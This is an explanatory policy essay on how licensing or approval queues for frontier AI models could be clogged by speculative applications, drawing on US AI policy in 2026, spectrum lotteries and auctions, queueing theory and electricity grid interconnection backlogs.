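# Designing approval queues for frontier AI models that speculative applications do not clog

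## How frontier AI models are approved today, and why queues matter

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. Few companies build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, where Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop them. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some members of Congress and some developers want the government to be able to stop such a model before it reaches the public. One way is to require developers to apply for permission before release. Officials would then have to review the applications, and some applications would wait.

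### Licences, queues and backlogs

A licence is official permission that a developer must have before it trains, releases or uses a model in a specified way. Milder rules differ mainly in what the developer may do while the regulator has not answered. A developer that needs a licence must wait. If the regulator only has a power to block, the developer may go ahead until someone stops it. If the law only requires tests or a notice, the developer may go ahead once it has supplied them.

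The approval pipeline covers every step from the filing of an application to the decision and the conditions that follow it. The queue is the set of applications filed but not yet decided, together with the rule that orders them. Some queue is normal because any review takes time. A backlog forms when the queue holds more applications than the regulator can decide within its own target time. Suppose a regulator can decide ten applications a year and aims to answer each within six months. It can decide a queue of five on time. If the queue holds twenty, fifteen are backlog, and a developer who joins the back of the line waits about two years.

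Suppose that ten of those twenty applications are speculative, meaning that the applicants are unlikely ever to use an approval and filed only to keep a chance at one or a place in line. Without them, the newcomer would wait one year instead of two. The extra year could make approval of a frontier model worthless, because rivals may overtake the model while it waits. The public also loses, because speculative applications leave reviewers less time for models that will be released.

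### What the US government does now

As of early December 2026, the United States has no statutory licensing queue for frontier models. Congress has passed no law requiring developers to get permission before they train or release one, and the states have not created permits of their own. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The federal government has voluntary arrangements with developers and, since June 2026, has shown that it is willing to use other powers when it objects to a release.

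The oldest voluntary arrangement is testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The centre was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine traces the testing to the Biden administration. Under agreements with major developers, the centre examines models before release for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after public release. They left out some frontier developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. Because the agreements are voluntary, developers do not have to wait for a verdict before releasing a model.

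In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws, and the White House began considering government access to models before release. President Trump declined to sign a first draft order that would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two versions.

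The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. They may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The same section states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

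The 30-day limit applies to access, not to a decision, because the order doesn't provide for any decision on release. The disclaimer covers only its own section, so the government keeps whatever powers it has under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). On 12 June the department applied export controls to the Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI, the next to launch, released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only as a limited preview, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July,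 twelve days after the preview began, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved the broad launch.

These dates come from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by a left-leaning think tank that is sharply critical of the president. It argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its product is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. It also warns of political favour in who gets approval. The argument about incentives is persuasive. Within four weeks, the public lost access to one company's models and another company held back a launch until officials agreed. But these are only two cases, and OpenAI lacked most of what a licence applicant normally has: a published standard to meet, a date by which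 to expect an answer, and a clear route of appeal.

The administration could have supplied some of this in its voluntary framework, which the order required within 60 days and which officials finalised in August. But CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell how many models were under review or in what order officials took them, so they could not have measured any informal queue.

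On 29 September AI companies signed further voluntary commitments with the president, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November 2026. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor inside the company may well slow a release, but the commitment to hire one does not make the auditor's consent a legal condition of release.

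### Proposals that would make approval binding

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced an early bill to oversee frontier AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that it would apply to developers whose systems cross a set threshold of computing power. These developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting those duties, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

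It resembles a licence, but the bill sets no pass mark. A developer whose model did badly in the tests would receive a formal report of the risks but could still release the model. The bill also does not define when a developer has "participated" enough to deploy. If officials took the word to mean a finished test, developers would have to wait for a test slot, and the Energy Department would have a queue that Congress never designed. The bill prepares for stricter oversight by requiring the department to send Congress, within 360 days of enactment, a plan for permanent oversight that includes recommendations on licensing.

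In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed going further. Its framework would give the government legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of models that carry a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Developers would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic done in training, and only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. These thresholds would keep the number of regulated firms small but would not limit how many models each firm put forward.

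By September the Senate was negotiating a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill with two main parts. It would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block certain releases, which a company could challenge in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who would run the tests. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Developers could not apply for approval of a permanently banned system, so that part of the bill would not create a queue.

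Amodei had meanwhile shifted his focus from release to the pace of development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which models improve so that work on risks can keep up. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The outline would let the government block risky training, which would involve officials well before there is a finished model to release.

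The speed limit would require a company that had trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a version for itself, but of only 14 days, a gap that Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the shorter period hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, the voluntary waits would add 84 days in total, while the proposed legal ones would add roughly 12 to 18 months. Under either version, a flood of new models would not lengthen anyone's wait, and a company could not gain by registering early. That is an advantage over a queue, but a fixed wait does not ensure that anyone uses the time to scrutinize the model.

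The newest bills go furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline for AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), then released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the two with a revised FRONTIER Act, a House bill whose July version would license private verifiers of AI models. They judge the SAFE draft the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external use, and would let CAISI order limits on how fast capabilities grow. But they describe only the MONITOR Act as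 a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model.

| Proposal | What it would hold up | What would end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (September 2025) | Release outside the company | Taking part in Energy Department tests, with no pass mark |
| Anthropic framework (June 2026) | Deployment, if the government blocks it | No wait unless the government acts |
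| Senate draft (September 2026) | Release, if the government blocks it | No wait unless the government acts, on the reported terms |
| Amodei's speed limit (November 2026) | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | The passing of 60 to 90 days |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal and external deployment | Tests against government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Release | Official approval |

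The MONITOR Act would therefore create a queue in the strict sense, and perhaps two. It relies on independent organisations to do the testing, so a developer might have to wait first for a verifier and then for the regulator. The SAFE draft could have much the same effect, since a model that must pass a government test has to wait until a government tester is free. State law might add more queues. Amodei wants any federal statute to set a minimum that states can exceed, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The Senate negotiators' draft would instead override state AI laws.

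None of this is close to taking effect. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse then, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE draft would apply only after 18 months, in mid-2028 at the earliest. There is still time to choose the rules of a queue before anyone joins it, an opportunity that regulators in other fields mostly did not have.

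### Three older queues

A company that wants to connect a power plant to the American grid must apply to whoever runs the transmission lines. It then waits while engineers work out whether the lines can carry the extra power, what new equipment they would need and how much of the cost the company must pay. After that, it waits for a connection agreement. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rewrote the rules for this queue in July 2023 with Order 2023.

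Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that phones, broadcasters and satellites use, and services on the same frequency in the same place can interfere with each other. Applicants wait for a regulator, in the United States usually the Federal Communications Commission, to grant them the right to transmit on a given band under stated conditions. Where that right is exclusive, granting it to one applicant shuts out the others.

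A drug company waits for the Food and Drug Administration to judge, from laboratory and trial results, whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. Applicants compete for the reviewers' time rather than for a scarce resource such as a radio frequency or capacity on a power line. Developers of frontier models would be in much the same position.

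## What makes an application speculative, and when it pays to file one

An application is speculative if, at filing, the applicant has less than a 50% chance of ever using the approval and files because a place in line, or a chance at a licence, is valuable in itself. Using an approval means training or releasing the model that the application describes. Selling the approval to another company does not count as use.

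Whether an application is speculative depends on what the applicant expects when it files, which a regulator cannot observe. A regulator that judged by withdrawals alone would misclassify a developer that filed in good faith but withdrew because its training run failed. It would also misclassify one that filed with little hope of having a product to release but ended up with one.

### Filings that are easy to mistake for speculation

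Some developers will file too soon. Suppose a company has budgeted and scheduled a training run for October and applies in March. It fully expects to use the approval, so its application is sincere. Reviewers may waste time on it if the design changes over the summer, but the company only needs to apply later.

A duplicate is another filing for something the applicant has already submitted. The applicant may sincerely want one approval and file the rest to improve its odds, as some employers did when several registered the same worker in the US lottery for skilled-worker visas.

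A company can profit from a blocking filing because it delays or excludes a rival, even if the company is certain it will never use the approval. Blocking is easiest where one grant rules out another, as with an exclusive radio frequency, but a company could also try it by filling a small review team's calendar. A charge big enough to discourage a developer with a doubtful project might not discourage a blocker, who could gain far more than the charge by delaying a competitor for a quarter.

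Finally, a company may file because it does not know whether the rule covers its model. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would impose a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A developer that sees a 10 per cent chance that the law applies to it, and expects the question to take 30 days to settle, faces an expected penalty of at least $3 million, so filing is worthwhile if it costs less than that. This protective filer will almost certainly release its model and doubts only whether it needs permission. A quick official answer about coverage, of the kind developers can already request under the June 2026 executive order, would remove its reason to file.

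### A place in line is an option

An option is a right to do something later without a duty to do it. A place in line works the same way: the applicant can take the approval when its turn comes, or walk away if the model has disappointed. Let *p* be the chance that the applicant will want the approval, *V* what holding the place will be worth to it in that case, and *c* the cost of filing. Filing pays when

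*p* × *V* > *c*.

Suppose a developer gives a project a 5 per cent chance of success, and a place in the queue would be worth $20 million if it succeeded. The place has an expected value of $1 million today. If an application costs $100,000, it pays the developer to file, even though the review will be wasted 19 times out of 20. The developer doesn't pay for the reviewers' time or for the delay to applicants further back in the queue.

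*V* is what the developer gains by applying before it knows whether the project has worked. It is not the value of the model, because the developer could always wait to find out and apply then. The gain depends on the length of the queue, and would be zero if the regulator answered every application on the day it arrived.

Suppose the $20 million in the example is the cost of one month's delay. Filing early then pays whenever the developer expects to wait more than about three days. If an application cost $1 million instead, the break-even wait would be one month. In general, the break-even wait in months is *c* divided by the product of *p* and the monthly cost of delay. Expectations about the queue can therefore be self-fulfilling. If developers expect a long queue, they file early and make it longer, but if they expect a short one, they have no reason to hold places in it and it stays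 short.

### Why cheap lotteries fill up

A lottery for a licence is the simplest case, because every applicant has the same chance. With *n* applicants and a licence worth *V*, each application is worth *V*/*n* on average. People keep applying as long as that exceeds the filing cost *c*, so entry stops at about *n* = *V*/*c*. A $1 million licence with a $500 filing cost draws about 2,000 applications, and together the applicants spend about $1 million, the full value of the licence.

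Making applications cheaper does not reduce the total that applicants spend. If the cost of applying falls from $500 to $250, the number of applicants doubles from 2,000 to 4,000. They still spend $1 million between them, and the agency has twice as many files to process. Staff at the US competition regulator, the FTC (1986), made this argument in a letter to the Federal Communications Commission, which was then giving away mobile phone licences by lottery. They expected applicants to spend as much in total on lotteries as on the elaborate hearings that the lotteries had replaced.

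The result assumes that anyone may enter, that applicants care only about expected profit, and that they can guess how many others will apply. It also assumes that preparing the application uses up the $500. If the $500 is instead a fee, the applicants are no better off, but the government has the money, so society has lost much less. The FTC staff thought the right fee could in principle drive away everyone except the best user of the licence. But officials would need to know what the licence was worth to each firm to set that fee.

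### What happened with American spectrum

From 1927 the US government held comparative hearings to choose among rival applicants for a frequency, ranking them by how well each would serve the public interest. In the early 1980s it had to hand out more than 1,400 cellular telephone licences, two in each of 734 local markets, with one going to an existing telephone company and the other to a newcomer.

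*Cellular licenses*, Gregson's history in the trade press, reports estimates that applicants typically spent several hundred thousand dollars to enter a hearing and often waited more than a year. One company sent the FCC 240 cartons of binders, and the weight of the paperwork broke shelves. Officials sometimes chose the winner based on a difference of one transmitter site. Companies still applied in growing numbers, so in May 1984 the FCC switched to lotteries for every market outside the 30 largest.

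Gregson's figures show how applications grew from one group of markets to the next.

| Markets, by size | Applications | What applicants expected when they filed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Nearly 200 | Hearing |
| 31–60 | More than 350 | Hearing |
| 61–90 | More than 550 | Hearing |
| 91–120 | More than 5,100 | Lottery |

Applications rose by about 60 per cent between the second group and the third, before the change, and roughly ninefold between the third and the fourth. Cheaper entry is the obvious explanation for most of that jump. The last round for metropolitan areas, in 1986, drew more than 37,000 applications.

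Later groups covered smaller towns, whose licences were worth less, so *V*/*c* should have fallen unless filing costs fell faster. But a speaker in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024) said that the least valuable cellular licences attracted about 400,000 lottery applications. By then, more people had heard that winners were getting rich, and a new industry had made applying almost effortless.

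The FCC had tried to keep amateurs out by allowing each citizen only one entry per market and requiring every applicant to show that it had the money and technical ability to build a telephone system. "Application mills" then produced the engineering plans and financial documents in bulk, and thousands of telephone companies appeared that existed only on paper (Hazlett, 1998, *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*). The winners included a plumber, an accountant and a welder who had no intention of building anything and sold their licences to companies that did.

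Applicants also pooled their chances by forming coalitions in which the winner kept a majority stake and the others, sometimes hundreds of them, took small shares. The FCC banned these partial settlements, and one mill's clients turned to "risk sharing" agreements instead. An administrative law judge called their filings part of "a massive scam" and dismissed 19 of them. The commission later granted all 19, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC Grants RSA Permits Once Called Lottery Scam*.

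The FCC's chairman, Mark Fowler, complained to a senator as early as May 1985 that many applicants treated the lottery as a "sweepstakes". Some hoped to resell a winning application, and others hoped a rival would buy them out before the draw. Federal oil leases had attracted similar speculation a few years earlier. The government charged a nominal fee and allowed one ticket per citizen. A Cato Institute article describes how middlemen responded by paying people in bars, sometimes with a drink, to sign blank forms.

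Hazlett cites a 1993 estimate, published with Robert Michaels, of how much the cellular lotteries wasted. By that estimate, applicants probably spent between $500 million and $1 billion on nearly 400,000 applications, or $1,250 to $2,500 each. The official fee was probably a small part of that. RCR Wireless puts it at $200 per licence in one lottery whose applications the FCC later cancelled.

By the simple formula, applicants should have spent as much as the licences were worth, but they spent far less. Hazlett adds that giving the licences away lost the Treasury several times what applicants spent, so their spending can have been only a fraction of the licences' value. *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs* (del Rosal, 2019), a review of attempts to measure such contests, likewise concludes that contestants spend far less than the whole prize is worth. *V*/*c* is therefore better read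 as an upper limit on the number of applications than as a forecast, though that limit can still be far above what an agency can handle.

### Why auctions discouraged speculators

Kwerel and Felker (1985), two FCC officials, proposed selling the licences. They argued that, because licences could be resold, an auction would usually lead to the same holders as a hearing or lottery eventually would. But an auction winner would have to pay a large sum, so far fewer people would apply. According to the FTC letter, they estimated that in a hypothetical cellular market an auction would cost the government and the applicants about one sixth as much as a hearing or lottery, saving roughly half a million dollars per market.

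Entering a lottery for a licence costs a speculator the same as it costs a company that would use the licence. In an auction, a speculator who plans to resell the licence has to outbid the companies it would sell to, so it can't profit if they bid what the licence is worth to them. Competition in an auction also raises money that the government can spend on something useful, whereas lawyers' time spent on a losing application is wasted.

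Congress did not authorise auctions until 1993, and it did so to raise money rather than to end the waste. A 1990 law had required it to find revenue for new spending, and Kwerel said in the Technology Policy Institute's interview *Evan Kwerel on the Origins of Spectrum Auctions* (2022) that this need for money was the compelling argument for members. For the eight years before 1993, officials had an analysis of the problem and a remedy, but they kept running lotteries.

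The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten nationwide paging-type licences for $617 million in five days. According to Gregson's *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*, the FCC told Congress in 1997 that applications took an average of 720 days to reach an award with hearings, 412 with lotteries and 233 with auctions. The comparison is rough because the agency was arguing for wider auction powers at the time, and the three methods had handled different licences in different decades.

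### NextWave: an option inside an auction

Auctions keep speculators out only if bidders have to pay. In 1996 the FCC reserved the C block of mobile licences for small businesses and let the winners pay in instalments over the life of the licence. NextWave, a company formed for the purpose, won 63 of the licences with bids of $4.74 billion. It paid about $500 million, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC v. NextWave*, and signed promissory notes for the rest.

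Like several other C-block winners, NextWave then had trouble raising money at the prices it had bid, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 1998. A bankruptcy court found that the licences had been worth little more than $1 billion when NextWave signed the notes, and ruled that the company could keep them for that sum. An appeals court reversed the ruling. NextWave then offered to pay in full, but the FCC replied that the missed payments had already cancelled the licences. The agency auctioned the same frequencies again, and the bids reached $15.85 billion.

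NextWave was in much the same position as the developer holding a place in line. Once it had paid its $500 million, it could keep the licences if they gained value, or try to shed the rest of the debt if they lost it. By the second auction, other bidders would pay over $11 billion more for the licences than NextWave had promised. The courts let NextWave keep them. In January 2003 the Supreme Court held 8–1 that bankruptcy law barred the FCC from revoking the licences for non-payment, as ABI's *High Court Rebukes FCC in NextWave* reports.

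The FCC had warned the court about this incentive in its brief. If bidders need not honour their bids, they can offer more than they expect a licence to earn and hope that its value rises. Instalments strengthen the incentive by giving bidders longer to wait. In *Auctions with Limited Liability through Default or Resale*, Pagnozzi and Saral similarly conclude from theory and laboratory experiments that bidders who can escape part of a loss may bid more aggressively, and that the wrong bidder may win.

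It is less clear whether NextWave set out to speculate. The brief gives one side of a lawsuit, and a company that misjudged the market would have behaved in much the same way. Most other C-block winners accepted the FCC's revised terms and then either paid or lost their licences. But the instalment plan gave every bidder the same option, whatever its intentions. By late 1997 the FCC had suspended instalment payments and was asking for full payment at the close of bidding in two forthcoming auctions.

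### Would licences for frontier models attract speculators?

The argument that an approval queue for frontier AI models would attract speculative applications rests on four premises: approval is scarce or slow, filing is cheap, applicants can withdraw without penalty, and a place in line has value. All four held for the cellular lotteries, but whether each holds for AI depends on rules that nobody has written yet.

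**Speculative filing can pay when approval is scarce or slow.** One objection is that safety licences are not scarce. As with a driving test, one candidate's pass does not use up another's, so a developer has no reason to grab an approval before its rivals do. Only about five companies lead frontier development in the United States, far fewer than 400,000 applicants. Revenue and spending thresholds like those in Anthropic's proposed framework would also exclude applicants such as plumbers.

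This objection rules out the lottery model, because entry cannot continue until *V*/*c* applicants have arrived if the law admits only a handful. The option model still applies, because a few companies can file many applications. Suppose licences are not scarce, but the regulator can review only ten applications a year and five developers each submit four. Even without speculation, applications arrive twice as fast as the regulator can review them. If every developer then adds one doubtful project for each serious one, there are 40 applications a year for ten reviews.

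The small number of companies both discourages and encourages speculative filing. A developer that files a doubtful application delays its own later models as well as everyone else's, which gives it some reason for restraint that one cellular applicant among thousands didn't have. But most of the delay would fall on its competitors, which is an advantage in a race. If the regulator also lets a company reorder its own applications, the doubtful filing need not delay the company's own models at all.

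A cap on training would make licences scarce. If lawmakers turned Amodei's call for pacing into a limit of ten large training runs a year, each licence granted to one company would be unavailable to its rivals. Companies would want licences to use, to keep from others and, if the law allowed it, to sell. The experience with spectrum licences would apply almost directly.

A large reward for being first could have a similar effect even if there were plenty of reviewers. Suppose the first company to release a new kind of model wins $500 million in business that its rivals never win back. A 5 per cent chance of that is worth $25 million, so each of the five would have good reason to file before its model was ready. If all five did so, none would gain a lead, and the regulator would have five unfinished models to examine.

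Speculative applications pay when filing costs little relative to the value of a place in the queue. Several hundred thousand dollars did not stop companies from entering the cellular hearings, and it would matter even less to a developer for which a month's delay cost $20 million. The stage at which the law requires approval matters more. Speculation is a much greater danger for a training licence than for a release licence, because a company must train a model before applying to release it, and few would spend that much just to hold a place. A company applying for permission to train needs only a plan. It could describe several possible training runs for little more than the cost of describing one, and consultants could supply the documents, as the mills did.

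Filing a speculative application is more attractive when the applicant can withdraw without penalty. Applicants that lost in the lotteries lost only their filing costs. A frontier developer would have to deal with the same officials again, and they would remember a company that withdrew half its applications. Investors and customers might also take a withdrawal as a sign that the model had failed its tests. These pressures are real but hard to measure, and a developer can nearly always say truthfully that its plans have changed.

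A formal charge for withdrawing would be more dependable. If the charge is *w*, filing pays only when *p* × *V* exceeds *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*. The developer in the earlier example had a 5 per cent chance of winning a place worth $20 million, and its application cost $100,000. A $1 million withdrawal charge would raise its expected cost to $1.05 million, just above its expected gain of $1 million, so it would not file. A developer with an 80 per cent chance would expect to gain $16 million at a cost of $300,000, and would still file.

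**A place has value.** Winners of cellular licences could sell them. If an approval covers only one model and the holder may not transfer it, most of its value would come from avoiding delay. If officials answered in twelve days, as they reportedly did for GPT-5.6, the developer in the example would not file a $1 million application on a 5 per cent chance that its project would succeed, but it would still file a $100,000 one. A place would be worth much more if a company could file for one model and later substitute another, because *p* would then be the chance that at least one of its projects succeeded.

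The premises are weakest for a release licence with a clear standard and enough reviewers, which might attract little speculation. They are strongest for permission to train under a national cap. A release licence with too few reviewers falls in between, and the likely speculators there would be the leading developers, filing for more models than they expect to release.

### Why the highest bidder would not be the safest

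Auctions worked better than hearings or lotteries for spectrum, but they would probably suit frontier model approvals less well if those did become scarce. An auction finds the applicant willing to pay the most, and Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, argue that this is usually the company best able to give consumers what they want. They set aside interference between users because any method of choosing licensees has to prevent it. The FCC can do that with technical limits that apply to whoever wins. With frontier models, the purpose of licensing is to judge harm to outsiders, which bids do not measure.

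Suppose two developers bid for one permit. The first expects a profit of $1 billion from a model that will do an expected $3 billion of damage to other people. The second expects a profit of $800 million from a model that will do $100 million of damage. If neither has to pay for the damage, the first wins by bidding a little over $800 million. Society loses $2 billion on balance, when it could have gained $700 million. Spending on safety puts a careful bidder at a further disadvantage. If the second developer put another $200 million into safeguards, it could afford to bid only $600 million.

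Making companies liable for the harm they cause would bring their bids closer to the social value of their models, but only up to what the companies could pay. A developer with $10 billion in assets has no financial reason to treat a $100 billion disaster as worse than a $10 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. NextWave's creditors faced a milder form of the same problem.

An auction could still have a limited use if the law capped the number of training runs. The regulator could first reject every plan that failed its safety standard, then sell the permits to the highest bidders among the rest. It would have to collect the money before issuing each permit. It would also still have to review every plan before the sale, so the auction would not shorten the review queue.

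## How a queue clogs: waiting times, withdrawals and repeated studies

A queue can clog because too many applications arrive, because reviewers can't decide them fast enough, or because reviewers have to redo finished work. Applicants face a long wait in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A fee may reduce the number of applications, and more staff may speed up decisions. Even with both, reviewers may still have to repeat work if one applicant's withdrawal invalidates their review of another application.

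### Why waits lengthen before capacity runs out

If applications arrived at even intervals and every review took the same time, nobody would have to wait for a reviewer until filings outnumbered reviews. In reality some weeks bring several filings and some reviews drag on, so lines form even when reviewers can keep up on average. The simplest formula for the result is

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

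Capacity is the number of reviews the agency can complete in a month, and arrivals is the number of applications it receives in a month. The answer is the total time from filing to decision, in months.

*To Queue or Not to Queue*, Hassin and Haviv's survey of research on how people behave in queues, gives the conditions under which the formula holds. Applications arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and a single reviewer handles them. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Everyone who joins stays until the decision, and the queue has run long enough to settle into a stable pattern, which can take years when the agency is close to full capacity.

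Suppose an agency can complete ten reviews a month, so an average review takes three days. If seven sincere applications arrive each month, the average applicant gets an answer in ten days. The table shows what happens as speculative applications are added.

| Filings a month | Average time from filing to decision | Average number of undecided applications | Total delay that one more filing causes others |
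|---|---|---|---|
| 7 sincere | 10 days | 2.3 | 23 days |
| 7 sincere, 2 speculative | 1 month | 9 | 9 months |
| 7 sincere, 2.5 speculative | 2 months | 19 | 38 months |
| 7 sincere, 3 speculative | Never settles | Keeps growing | No limit |

Adding two speculative filings a month triples the wait, even though the reviewer is still idle a tenth of the time. Adding one more every two months then doubles that longer wait. Once filings arrive, on average, as fast as the reviewer can process them, the reviewer can never make up the time lost in quiet weeks, so the queue never settles at a stable length.

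The wait depends on how much review times vary, as well as on their average. Under a more general formula that Hassin and Haviv also give, an applicant in the nine-a-month queue waits 27 days for its review to begin. If every review took exactly three days, the wait would be half as long. If nine reviews in ten took one day and the tenth took 21, the average review would still last three days, but applicants would wait more than two months. An agency that reviewed minor updates and new models in the same queue might well have that kind of mix.

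The formula also assumes that applicants file independently, which frontier developers would not do. Five companies that watch one another's launches would tend to file at about the same time, and bunched filings make waits longer than the formula predicts.

### The case for a toll

An extra application takes three days of the reviewer's time, so everyone who files before the queue next empties waits about three days longer. At nine filings a month, the queue takes ten months to empty on average, and about 90 others file in that time. Their delays add up to nine months, but the applicant that caused them considers only its own wait of a month.

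In the example, seven of every nine filings are sincere, so about seven of the nine months of delay fall on sincere applicants. If a month's delay costs each of them $20 million, as it did for the developer in the earlier example, a speculative filing that might cost $100,000 to submit costs them about $140 million in total.

Hassin and Haviv show that when applicants cannot see the line before they join, the most efficient entry fee equals the delay cost that one more applicant imposes on the others. The agency has to measure that cost at the level of traffic that remains once it charges the fee. If the best level were seven filings a month, the delay would be 23 days and the fee about $16 million, far less than a fee calculated from the crowded queue.

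The idea goes back to Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*. In his model, each arriving customer sees the length of the line and decides whether to join. All customers gain the same reward from being served and lose the same amount for each day in line. A customer joins whenever the reward is at least as large as its expected loss from waiting, and ignores the fact that later customers will find a longer line.

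Suppose the reward is $18 million and a month's delay again costs $20 million. An average review takes three days, so each review ahead of an applicant, and its own, costs it $2 million in delay. The ninth applicant in line expects waiting to cost $18 million, so it just breaks even, and a tenth would stay away. Without a toll, applicants therefore keep joining until the line reaches nine. If they arrive at ten a month, as fast as the agency can review them, their combined gain is greatest when the line never exceeds three. A toll of $11 million would keep the line to three, because the third applicant expects to gain $12 million before paying it and the fourth only $10 million.

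Naor pointed out that an official limit on the line's length would work as well as a toll. He also warned that an agency free to maximise its own revenue would charge too much. In this example it would charge $14 million and keep the line to two, leaving the reviewer idle too often.

Naor's toll limits how many customers join the queue, and since they are all alike, it does not matter which of them it turns away. A licensing agency would care a great deal, because it would want the toll to deter a developer with a 5 per cent chance of using an approval but not one with an 80 per cent chance. Naor's customers also leave for good when the line is too long, whereas a developer that cannot lawfully release its model without a licence would come back the following week. Naor's model also counts only the gains and losses of applicants and the agency, so it leaves out the public's interest in a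 careful review.

### What became of the power plants in line

The best data on clogged queues come from the American electricity grid. *Queued Up*, an annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that a typical plant that began operating in 2024 had applied for its grid connection 55 months earlier (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025). The wait was 36 months for plants that opened in 2015 and 22 months for those that opened in 2008. The trend is clear, although the researchers had opening dates for only 72 per cent of operating plants.

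The laboratory's next edition came out in July 2026. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of it, only 13 per cent of the generating capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025. Developers had withdrawn 75 per cent, and the rest was still undecided or unbuilt. More than 40 per cent withdraw even after signing a connection agreement, the contract that ends the review. In 2025 the median applicant took well over three years to reach that agreement and more than five to start producing power.

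The 75 per cent is not the share of speculators, because a power project also needs land, permits, finance and a buyer for its electricity, and can fail for lack of any of them. Outside events also affect withdrawals. Developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts in 2025, and Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) attributes the surge late that year partly to changes in tax law and partly to large groups of projects reaching a deadline to pay or leave. Withdrawals slowed to 245 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, according to the same company's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

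### How one withdrawal can lead to another

To study a new plant, grid engineers must model the plants ahead of it in the queue as if they were already running, then work out which power lines or transformers the new plant would overload. If one of those earlier plants withdraws, the model includes power that the plant will never supply. Pearl Street Technologies, which sells software for such studies, explains in *The Dynamics of Interconnection Queues* that a developer may then face upgrade costs quite different from those a new study would assign.

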